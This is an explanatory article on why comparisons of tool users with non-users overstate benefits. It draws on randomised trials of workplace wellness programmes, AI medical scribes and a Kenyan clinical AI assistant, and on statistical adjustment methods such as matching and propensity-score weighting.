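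The eighth product, Virta, got a better rating. It guides patients through a very strict diet intended to induce ketosis, in which the body burns fat for fuel, and some patients' diabetes goes into remission. But PHTI says the larger benefits apply to people who complete the programme, and people who can keep to such a diet are unlikely to be typical patients. Some may complete it because it is already working for them. PHTI rated this evidence as less certain and listed adherence among ordinary users as an open question.

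The American health insurer Oscar bought one of these diabetes products, and its *How well do digital health interventions work?* describes three years of data on members who activated it. HbA1c fell a lot among members who started with very high levels, and hardly at all among those who started with good control. Almost all the improvement came in the first three months.

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern if people signed up after a bad test result. Oscar's explanation is that many of these members had not been measuring their blood sugar regularly, so any contact that got them started might have helped. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one the particular product would deserve little credit. Oscar estimated savings of $22 to $25 a month per active member by comparing changes in costs with those of a control group. Supplies cost about $14 of that,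 leaving $8 to $11, while most employers paid about $64 a month for such a product.

Elsewhere, companies still compare users with non-users. In *The Impact of a Workforce Mental Health Program*, Penev, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied medical spending among employees at four companies who were eligible for a mental health programme. They matched users with non-users on demographics, location and medical factors, producing 2,791 pairs for 2018 and 3,883 for 2019. The team included staff from Lyra Health, which sells mental health benefits to employers. Matching of this kind makes the two groups look alike in the insurance records, but it can't account for what led one of two similar employees to seek help and the other not to. The Illinois results suggest that such unrecorded differences can matter a great deal.

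### What else could explain the smaller effects?

A randomised estimate can be lower than an earlier one for reasons other than engagement selection bias. For example, an intention-to-treat estimate includes people who ignored the offer, which dilutes the effect. Dilution can't explain the Illinois contrast, because Jones and colleagues had already scaled up the randomised estimate to describe the effect of participating.

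A badly run programme can't explain why the two analyses disagree either. Both used the same records from the same programme and year. If iThrive was too weak to help anyone, comparing participants with non-participants should also have shown no effect.

Selection does not fully explain why earlier estimates differed from this trial's, however. Jones and colleagues collected 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affected medical spending and absence. Their 95% confidence intervals excluded 94 of these, including 21 of the 22 that came from randomised trials. Participants in those trials had not selected themselves into the treatment group, so some other factor must explain why the results differed.

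Publication bias, the tendency for researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave others unpublished, could explain much of the disagreement between trials. Using the 40 earlier studies that reported standard errors, Jones and colleagues estimated that a result with a p-value above 0.05 was only a third as likely to be published as a statistically significant reduction in spending or absence. After they corrected for this, the average effect was still a reduction but was indistinguishable from zero. The correction depends on a model of how results get published.

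Defenders of wellness programmes tend to blame the particular programmes tested in the two trials. Commenting on the Illinois trial, HERO (2018), an American organisation that promotes workplace health, advised its members to be wary when a single study appears to overturn decades of research. When the BJ's results came out, HERO called the evaluation rigorous but the programme "very basic". Employees at BJ's had completed an average of only 1.3 of the eight modules. An editorial quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2019) suggested that employers try more targeted programmes, such as ones for workers at higher risk.

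This point has some merit, but weak engagement is also normal. Jones and colleagues cite a survey of employers with wellness programmes in which fewer than half of eligible employees completed health screenings, and participation in wellness activities was below 20% at most firms. Both rates were higher in the Illinois study. The programme a typical employer buys would probably do no better than iThrive, though an ideal one might.

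Ron Goetzel, who researches workplace health programmes, argued that the Illinois study might have found larger effects with a more intensive programme, higher participation or a longer follow-up. In a short reply, *The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study*, Jones and colleagues agreed that a different programme might have different results, but pointed out that iThrive ran for two years, which was long enough for effects to emerge according to earlier studies. Goetzel also wrote that they had not reported the programme's cost. They replied that they had reported it, an average of $271 per participant, and had calculated the return on it.

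Goetzel's third point was that methods such as multivariate regression suit wellness programmes better than randomised trials do. The authors replied that they had tried regression on their own data, with a comprehensive set of controls, and had got the wrong answer. This is a strong reply for iThrive, but it does not show that regression would fail equally badly for every programme.

The same disagreement followed a second paper on the trial. Critics pointed to a non-randomised study in which participation in a wellness programme was associated with better cardiovascular health. In *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs*, Reif, Jones and Molitor (2020) again accepted that programmes differ, but said that comparing volunteers with other employees was not a reliable way to find out which ones work.

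Researchers at the University of Rochester continue to argue that programme design explains the mixed record. *The Financial Impact of an Employee Wellness Program* (Boyce, DeVoe and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier finding that nearly half of enrolled employees with moderate to high cardiovascular risk did better than initially predicted. The Rochester programme may well be better than iThrive, but measuring its contribution would require a randomised control group, because people who enrol may be more determined than others to improve, and some who enter with high risk scores would score lower next time anyway.

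J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, compared the two trials in *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health* (2019). The comparison suggests that employees with poor health habits had the most to gain but were less likely to join. If so, a programme could have no detectable effect on its participants and still be able to help those who did not join. Financial rewards did not reliably attract these employees. In Illinois, larger rewards for the screening made participation more equal between different types of employees, but larger rewards for the activities widened the gap between people with healthy and unhealthy habits.

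The result also depends on the care the control group receives. PHTI distinguishes standard care, which follows clinical guidelines, from usual care, which is what patients receive in practice and almost always falls short of the guidelines. A diabetes app might improve on usual care but not on standard care. If usual care gets better over the years, later trials of the same app will find smaller effects.

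Trials of mental health apps and therapy chatbots can similarly compare the product with a waiting list or with another form of support. Suppose people's depression scores improve by 2 points while they wait, by 4 if they keep a mood diary and by 5 if they talk to a chatbot. The chatbot's effect is 3 points compared with waiting and 1 point compared with the diary. A reader who sees the smaller figure in a newer trial might wrongly conclude that the older trial was biased, when the two trials used different control groups.

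### Which benefits survived?

Some effects remained under randomisation. In Illinois, the offer raised the share of employees who had ever had a health screening by nearly 4 percentage points after one year and 3 after two. *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, a National Bureau of Economic Research results page summarising the second paper on the trial, reports no significant changes in 16 clinical measurements, such as blood pressure, over two years. However, 92.2% of the offered group reported having a primary care doctor after two years, compared with 86.1% of the control group. These percentages come from 1,200 and 554 people, about 36% of each group, so the result is less reliable than those based on insurance claims.

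Employees may also value a programme that has no measurable effect on their health. Baicker and Song concluded that the programme at BJ's might be worth buying as a benefit workers like, but that the evidence for it as a way to save money or treat chronic disease was "underwhelming".

Most of the effects that held up under randomisation are close to what the programme directly did. iThrive provided screenings and increased the share of employees who had been screened. For it to lower medical bills, an employee would also have had to learn something from the screening, change a habit, keep it up and avoid an illness that would otherwise have cost money within 30 months. People who chose to participate already had lower medical bills, so comparing them with non-participants could make it seem as if all of this had happened.

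Digital tools for high blood pressure partly fit this pattern. PHTI (2024) compared three types with usual care on 13 outcome measures. It found that tools focused on managing medication produced rapid and clinically meaningful improvements in blood pressure, while those that sent home readings to a doctor or tried to change patients' behaviour did not. The right dose of an effective drug lowers blood pressure directly, whereas coaching works only if the patient keeps up changes to her daily habits. All three types of tool increased total health spending.

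## What have trials of AI tools in clinics found?

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the clinical note for the doctor to check and edit. Researchers have studied scribes with user surveys, comparisons of adopters with non-adopters, and randomised trials, so readers can compare the results of these methods for the same kind of tool. Two large studies at a network of clinics in Kenya examined a different assistant, which checks clinicians' decisions for errors. Only the first study reported a clear benefit, but engagement selection bias does not explain the difference.

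### What users of scribes report

The physicians quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* disagreed about how much time their scribe saved. One estimated 15 minutes a day and another about two hours a week, while a third found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". Each was comparing the time a note took with a guess about how long it would have taken without the scribe.

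Surveys taken before and after adoption have a similar problem. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore 'Joy' in Medicine* describes surveys of more than 1,400 clinicians at two American health systems. The share of scribe users with burnout fell by 21.2 percentage points, according to MedPage Today's *Ambient Dictation Works and Reduces Burnout* (2025), which notes that response rates were relatively low. The surveys had no randomised control group, and clinicians who had stopped using the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

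### Adopters compared with non-adopters

Electronic health record systems log how long clinicians spend in them, so researchers don't have to estimate that time. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, used these logs to compare 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. They counted anyone who received access as an adopter, even if they never used the scribe. At four of the five systems, clinicians had opted in.

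The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in adopters' time with the change in everyone else's. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adoption was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7) and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (13.7 to 18.3). These are reductions of about 3% and 10%. Total time in the record system may have fallen by less than documentation time because clinicians used some of the time they saved to answer messages or review test results.

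Selection would have made the scribe look less effective in a comparison made only after the rollout, because adopters started out spending more time on documentation. Before the rollout, they spent 2.68 hours on it per eight scheduled hours, compared with 2.55 hours for non-adopters. Afterwards the averages were 2.57 and 2.66. The later figures alone show adopters spending about 5 minutes less than non-adopters. Adding the initial gap of about 8 minutes gives an estimated saving of about 13 minutes. The full analysis gives 16, probably in part because these simple averages start everyone's "after" period in the month when the first clinician at each institution got a scribe, and many adopters got theirs later.

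The reported gain of 0.49 visits a week also depends on the comparison with non-adopters. Adopters' weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, but non-adopters' fell further, from 26.3 to 24.5.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27.3 fewer minutes on documentation, compared with 9.8 fewer for other adopters. But clinicians chose how much to use it, and the frequent users had spent longer on notes to begin with, so the extra use may not have caused the whole difference. Rotenstein and colleagues say that only about 32% of adopters used the scribe this often, but they counted 452 clinicians with no usage data as infrequent users. Among those with data, the share was 43%.

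Selection can also occur when physicians choose which visits to use a tool for. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* explains that emergency physicians at Stanford decided patient by patient whether to use a scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, summarises a study of 8,740 visits to an academic emergency department, where physicians used a scribe in 11.2% of visits. The most active 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe. Documentation during the shift took 2 minutes 45 seconds with the scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds without it, but physicians tended to use it for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter, and those notes might have been quicker to write even without a scribe.

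### Two randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Compared with the group without a scribe, time spent writing each note fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

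Nabla's 9.5% time saving is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the roughly 70% of notes that physicians wrote without the scribe. If Nabla saved no time on those notes, it must have saved about a third of the time on the others. That larger saving would apply only to the kinds of visits where physicians chose to use Nabla.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the control group. A before-and-after study of only Nabla's users would have shown all 41 seconds as the scribe's effect, although more than 40% of that improvement would probably have happened without it. For a physician who writes 20 notes a day, the remaining 23 seconds per note would save less than 8 minutes a day.

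A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect. Researchers randomly assigned 66 practitioners to three groups, which got a scribe made by Abridge at different times over 24 weeks. Practitioners still waiting for the scribe served as the comparison. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the researchers chose this design because giving the scribe to everyone at once was impractical. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that Abridge did not fund the trial.

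Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe reduced time on notes by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. Practitioners used it for 38% of the notes written during the study. That total includes notes from weeks when some practitioners did not yet have the scribe, so the share among those who had it was probably higher.

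UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, says documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day. That figure matches the trial's estimate for a different outcome, work outside working hours, which fell by 0.50 hours a day. When the researchers removed the highest 3% of daily observations, the reduction in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant.

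| Study | How clinicians got the scribe | Use | Change in time on notes (95% confidence interval) | Change in work exhaustion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five health systems | Mostly by opting in | Half of visits or more for 32% of adopters | −16.0 minutes per 8 scheduled hours (−18.3 to −13.7), or 10% | Not measured |
| UCLA, Nabla | Random assignment | 29.5% of visits | −9.5% per note (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
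| UCLA, DAX | Random assignment | 33.5% of visits | −1.7% per note (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Wisconsin | Random start date | 38% of all notes | −22 minutes a day (−33 to −10) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

### Did opting in inflate the estimate?

The trials don't consistently show smaller effects than the comparison of adopters with non-adopters. The effect of DAX at UCLA was smaller than the 10% reduction among adopters, while Nabla's was about the same. The Wisconsin estimate of 22 minutes is larger than the adopters' 16, although its confidence interval includes 16. For work outside working hours, the trial estimate was 30 minutes a day, compared with a statistically insignificant 3 minutes among adopters. The units, products and workplaces differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results don't resemble those of the Illinois wellness programme, where most of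 the apparent benefits disappeared under randomisation.

The adopter study had some advantages over the Illinois comparison of participants with non-participants. Rotenstein and colleagues compared each clinician's time before and after adoption, which removes stable differences between people, such as a habit of writing long notes. They also grouped clinicians by access, so those who ignored their scribe still counted as adopters. In addition, a scribe directly helps with writing notes, whereas a wellness programme can lower medical bills only through a long chain of changes. The study could still be biased if clinicians tended to opt in when their paperwork was unusually heavy and about to ease.

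The trials also relied partly on willing participants. UCLA's researchers recruited physicians through department-wide emails and referrals from managers, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the trial report. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but it can't show how a scribe would affect physicians who didn't respond to recruitment.

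### Burnout

Scribes appear to have a clearer effect on how clinicians feel than on how long they work. In Wisconsin, scores for work exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, though professional fulfilment did not rise meaningfully. Physicians at UCLA reported less exhaustion with either product. The reported improvement was at least as large with DAX as with Nabla, even though DAX saved no detectable time.

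Saving time is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* similarly says that the modest time savings in the adopter study were unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. A doctor who no longer has to type during the conversation may find the visit less tiring even if the note takes just as long to finish.

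Expectations could also explain some of the improvement. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who had hoped for one may have rated their work more favourably if they got it, or less favourably if they didn't. Randomisation does not prevent this. The UCLA researchers treated their burnout findings as provisional and called for larger trials. In a study by Harvey and colleagues (2026), clinicians spent less time on notes and felt that their workload had fallen, but their symptoms of burnout did not change significantly.

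In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) randomised the order in which 160 volunteer clinicians used two ambient scribes. This design can show which scribe reduces burnout more, but not how much either one helps.

### Two studies of the same assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training. Its assistant, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic medical record. When a clinician finishes entering part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis, a language model checks the entry and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means the model has found a potentially serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

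*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the AI assistant. Clinicians with access made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

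*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 16 Penda clinics, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others.

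In the 2025 study, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to have access to the assistant, so engagement selection bias from keener clinicians choosing to use it cannot explain why the result was better than in 2026. The results differ because the 2025 study emphasised rated errors, while the 2026 study emphasised patients' health.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

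In the raw figures from the 2026 trial, the odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with the assistant than in the control group (odds ratio about 1.08). But after adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77).

The likely reason is that patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Zimmerman, the largest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the assistant group and 401 in the control group. Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. Because the researchers randomised only 103 officers, chance could easily produce such imbalances. If treatment failure was more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the assistant, the raw comparison would make the assistant look worse than it was.

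This can reverse a result. Suppose one clinic treats mild cases and another treats severe ones, and the assistant reduces failures by a fifth at both.

| | Mild clinic | Severe clinic | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 70 of 7,000 (1.0%) | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) |
| With the assistant | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) | 224 of 7,000 (3.2%) | 248 of 10,000 (2.5%) |

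The assistant helps at each clinic but appears harmful overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic that treats severe cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, so it relies more on comparisons between patients at the same clinic. It also prevents a few officers with many patients from dominating the result, which may account for part of the change. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant, as we would expect if this explanation were right. But each of those estimates was imprecise, and the estimation method pulls them towards the overall average.

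The adjusted result is more informative than the raw one, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. The researchers estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the assistant group and 29 in the control group, which is a small share of all patients but a substantial number compared with the 102 and 94 failures they recorded.

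### Better records and healthier patients

Process outcomes are measures of what clinicians do, and patient outcomes are measures of what happens to patients' health. Both Penda studies measured both kinds, and their results are much closer when each kind is compared separately.

| Study | Process outcome | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9% to 24.2%) | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% (p = 0.23) |
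| 2026 | 74% higher odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis (28% to 136%) | 2.2% treatment failure, compared with 2.0% (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08) |

The assistant improved the ratings of clinicians' work in both studies, but neither study detected an effect on patients' health. The patient outcomes in the 2025 study are weak evidence for or against an effect, because only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

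Part of the improvement in ratings may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The raters in the 2025 study saw only what clinicians had written, and the assistant prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always asked about a symptom but now recorded the answer would get a better rating for the same care. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the records, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. They acknowledged that clinicians might have learned to write records that language models rate highly.

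Better decisions may also have little effect on most patients. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the 2026 trial's authors, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own. A wrong diagnosis of a cold may make no difference two weeks later. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them.

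Patients' reports can make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whose clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted a prescription they didn't need. An assistant that stopped clinicians from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve treatment while making some patients less satisfied.

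### Access, use and adherence

A clinician may have access to an assistant without using it, or use it without following its advice. With scribes, the larger gap is between access and use, since the physicians at UCLA used theirs in only about a third of visits. Clinicians had to click a button to open an earlier version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made it run automatically, so it was used in nearly every visit with a clinician who had access, though that did not mean the clinician followed its advice.

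In the 2026 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a red alert. They considered the assistant's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The trial's odds ratio therefore describes the effect of giving clinicians an assistant whose most urgent advice they usually follow only in part. Full adherence might have had a larger effect, but dividing the result by 19.5% would not estimate that effect, because advice that clinicians follow partly, or consider and reject, can still change what they do. Clinicians may also learn from past alerts. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the assistant's first check produced a red signal fell from 45%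 to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not.

Adherence can also change while access stays the same. At the start of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red signal unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then made the assistant faster and more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors comes from this later period, so it reflects the combined effect of the assistant and the coaching. In the first month, before the coaching began, the estimated reduction was 6.4% and not statistically significant.

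## Can statistical adjustment replace randomisation?

Many companies have detailed records of who used an AI assistant but no randomised control group. Their analysts can try to remove engagement selection bias by comparing users with non-users who were similar beforehand. Andrew McAfee's blog post *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution* describes a retailer whose software engineers could choose whether to use a coding assistant. Those who used it completed over 40% more pieces of work than those who didn't, but they had also been more productive before the assistant was available. After adjustment, the estimated benefit was about 12%.

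McAfee co-founded Workhelix, the company that produced this estimate and sells similar analyses, and he does not explain the method. The retailer ran no trial, so nobody can tell whether 12% is right.

### How the methods work

In the invented population from the first section, users score 7 points more than non-users, but the assistant adds only 1 point. The other 6 points arise because motivated people, who would score 70 without the assistant, use it more often than everyone else, who would score 60. An analyst who had recorded everyone's motivation could recover the true effect in several ways.

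**Regression** fits an equation to the data, in this case:

score = 60 + 10 × (motivated) + 1 × (used the assistant)

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The software finds the numbers that fit best, and the last one is the estimated effect. With more complicated data, the estimate can be wrong if the equation has the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true relationship is a curve.

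**Matching** pairs each user with a non-user who has the same recorded characteristics, then averages the differences in their scores. Motivated users score 71 and their matches 70, while other users score 61 and their matches 60. Exact matches become scarce when there are many characteristics, so analysts often match on the **propensity score**, the probability that someone with given recorded characteristics uses the assistant. Here it is 0.8 for motivated people, 80% of whom use the assistant, and 0.2 for the others. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that matching on this number alone removes the bias if matching on all the recorded characteristics would.

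**Weighting** uses the same propensity score, p, to make the non-users resemble the users. Each non-user counts p / (1 − p) times, which is 4 for a motivated person and 0.25 for anyone else. In every 100 people, the 10 motivated non-users then count as 40, and the 40 other non-users count as 10. The non-users' weighted average is 68, 1 point below the users' average of 69.

Imbens and Xu (2024) explain in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that statisticians now tend to favour "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of who gets the treatment. In large samples, these methods give the right answer if either model is correct.

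All these methods assume that among people who are alike on the recorded variables, who uses the assistant is as good as random. Economists call this unconfoundedness. The methods also require overlap, meaning that for every kind of user there are some similar non-users. Analysts can check for overlap in the data, but they can't test unconfoundedness directly.

### What the records leave out

Large employers can record a lot about who adopts a tool. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three authors work. They examined who first tried Copilot CLI, an AI agent run from the command line. An engineer's odds of trying it were 82% higher if her manager had used it in the previous two weeks. Her odds were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues who shared her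 manager's manager had used it than if none had. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests (proposed code changes) a week had 34% higher odds than those who had created none.

Researchers estimate that adopters of Copilot CLI or Claude Code, a similar tool from Anthropic, merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. An analyst can adjust for an engineer's manager, colleagues and past output. But personnel files and usage logs rarely show how motivated she is, whether she has just received a task that suits the tool, or how good she is at writing prompts. Any of these could affect both her use of the tool and her output.

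Adjusting for an imperfect measure of the missing variable can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a questionnaire correctly classifies 80% of people in the invented population as motivated or not. Comparing users with non-users who gave the same answers reduces the gap from 7 points to about 5.4. Since the true effect is 1 point, the adjustment removes only about a quarter of the 6-point bias.

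Controlling for things that happen after adoption can make an estimate worse. Suppose a coin toss decides which students get a tutoring assistant, and half of each group is motivated. Motivated students practise every day with or without the assistant and score 70. The others practise daily only if they have the assistant, which raises their score from 60 to 64. The group with the assistant averages 67 and the group without it 65, a benefit of 2 points. But if we control for practice by comparing only students who practise daily, the averages are 67 with the assistant and 70 without it. The assistant then appears to lower scores by 3 points, because the daily practisers without it are all motivated, while half of those with it are not.

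An analyst might control for daily practice in order to compare similar students. Everyone with the assistant practises daily, and their average score is 67. In the other group, only the motivated students practise daily, and they average 70. The assistant would appear to lower scores by 3 points, even though the data came from a randomised experiment. Analysts should therefore adjust only for variables that the assistant could not have changed, which usually means those measured before adoption.

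### How adjusted estimates compare with trials

In a within-study comparison, researchers take a programme already evaluated in a randomised trial, replace the control group with non-participants, and test whether statistical adjustment gives the same estimate as the trial. Robert LaLonde published the best-known example in 1986. He used a trial of the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of work experience to Americans with very poor job prospects. He replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys. The table shows some of his estimates of how much the programme raised men's annual earnings, as reproduced by Imbens and Xu.

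| Method | Trial control group | Household survey (PSID) | Population survey (CPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, education and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Comparing changes in earnings since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables, including 1975 earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of statistical method made little difference with a randomised control group, but with the surveys it could determine whether the programme appeared to help or harm. The men in the surveys had earned roughly $14,000 to $19,000 in 1975, compared with about $3,000 for the men in the programme, so most of them were poor substitutes for the control group. For women, some estimates instead overstated the benefit. Comparing their changes in earnings with those of women in the household survey gave a benefit of $3,097,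 whereas the trial had found $851.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also available, and used propensity scores to discard survey respondents who did not resemble the trainees. Their estimates came close to the trial's result for this subset, $1,794. But when Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to the same trainees, the estimates were near the trial's result with one survey and ranged from $4 to $2,420 with the other. For LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates were negative.

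Better data might solve the problem, and few organisations have more data about people than Facebook. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 randomised Facebook advertising experiments, following an earlier study of 15. It ignored each control group and compared people in the treatment group who had seen the advertisement with those who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics. These included age, interests, recent activity, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely each person was to respond.

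The study tested propensity score matching and double machine learning, a doubly robust method that uses flexible models to predict both who sees the advertisement and who responds. The table shows the median increase in each type of response among people who saw the advertisement.

| Response | Randomised experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
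| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The errors were large, and most were overestimates. In roughly four cases out of five, adjustment by each method brought the estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison was. However, the more accurate method still estimated a median effect on final steps almost five times the true one. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. An automated auction decides which advertisement each person sees, and Facebook does not keep all the information that went into each auction.

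These errors may not carry over directly to AI assistants. A modest bias can obscure the small effect of an advertisement, but would be less likely to obscure the effect of an assistant that halves the time a task takes. But most schools and employers know far less about their users than Facebook does.

### When adjustment works better

Adjustment is most credible when analysts know why some people got the treatment and others did not. If a company hands out licences strictly in order of hiring date, adjusting for hiring date deals with the main difference between the groups. If employees choose whether to get a licence, analysts have to guess at their reasons.

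A long history of outcomes before adoption also helps, because past results partly reflect traits that nobody recorded. Imbens and Xu discuss a study of how the size of a lottery prize affected later earnings in Massachusetts. Players with larger and smaller prizes differed somewhat, perhaps because some bought more tickets, but the researchers had six years of earnings from before the win. After adjustment, the data passed the checks described below. The study of AI scribes at five health systems adjusted for each clinician's earlier time on notes, and its results were not far from those of the trials. But earlier data doesn't guarantee that adjustment will work, as the adjusted estimates from the Illinois wellness programme showed.

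Some questions cannot feasibly be studied by randomisation. Nobody is going to randomly assign doctors to work with or without an AI assistant for ten years to see how their diagnostic skills change. For such questions, a careful adjusted estimate may be the best evidence available, and it will usually be better than an unadjusted comparison.

### Checking for hidden differences

Analysts can't test unconfoundedness directly, but they can look for signs that it fails. One way is to estimate an effect that must be zero, either by pretending that everyone adopted the assistant a year earlier than they did or by examining an outcome that the assistant could not have changed. If a coding assistant appears to have reduced its users' sick days in the year before its release, users and non-users differ in some way that the adjustment has missed.

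The job training data fail this kind of test. Imbens and Xu used the same methods to estimate the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The trial's control group gave estimates close to zero, but both surveys gave large negative ones, whatever the method. One of those surveys had reproduced the trial's result for later earnings, so its earlier success may have been partly luck. Without a trial for comparison, the failed test would have been an analyst's only warning.

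Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest case, the bias from a hidden trait equals its effect on the outcome multiplied by how much more common it is among users. In the invented population, motivation adds 10 points and is 60 percentage points more common among users, so the bias is 10 × 0.6 = 6 points. If an adjusted study reported a benefit of 2 points, a hidden trait that adds 10 points would only have to be 20 percentage points more common among users to explain the whole benefit.

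Kapoor, Narayanan and Manchanda used a more formal version in *Does Access to Human Coaches Lead to More Weight Loss*. They studied customers of a weight-loss app who had paid for either an AI coach or an AI coach plus a human one, and matched the two groups on propensity scores. Customers with a human coach lost more weight. The researchers then supposed that a hidden factor made one of two matched customers more likely than the other to choose the human coach. The result stopped being significant at the 5% level if the factor raised the odds of that choice by about 30%, and at the 10% level if it raised them by about 50%.

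Kapoor and colleagues concluded that hidden selection was not a major concern, but a 30% difference in odds is not large. At Microsoft, having a manager who used Copilot CLI was associated with 82% higher odds of trying it. A customer who is determined to lose weight could easily have 30% higher odds of paying for a human coach. In the researchers' favour, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the hidden factor also predicts weight loss almost perfectly. But matching left some differences even in recorded factors, including age and how long customers had used the free version of the app.

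### Claude Code and programming languages

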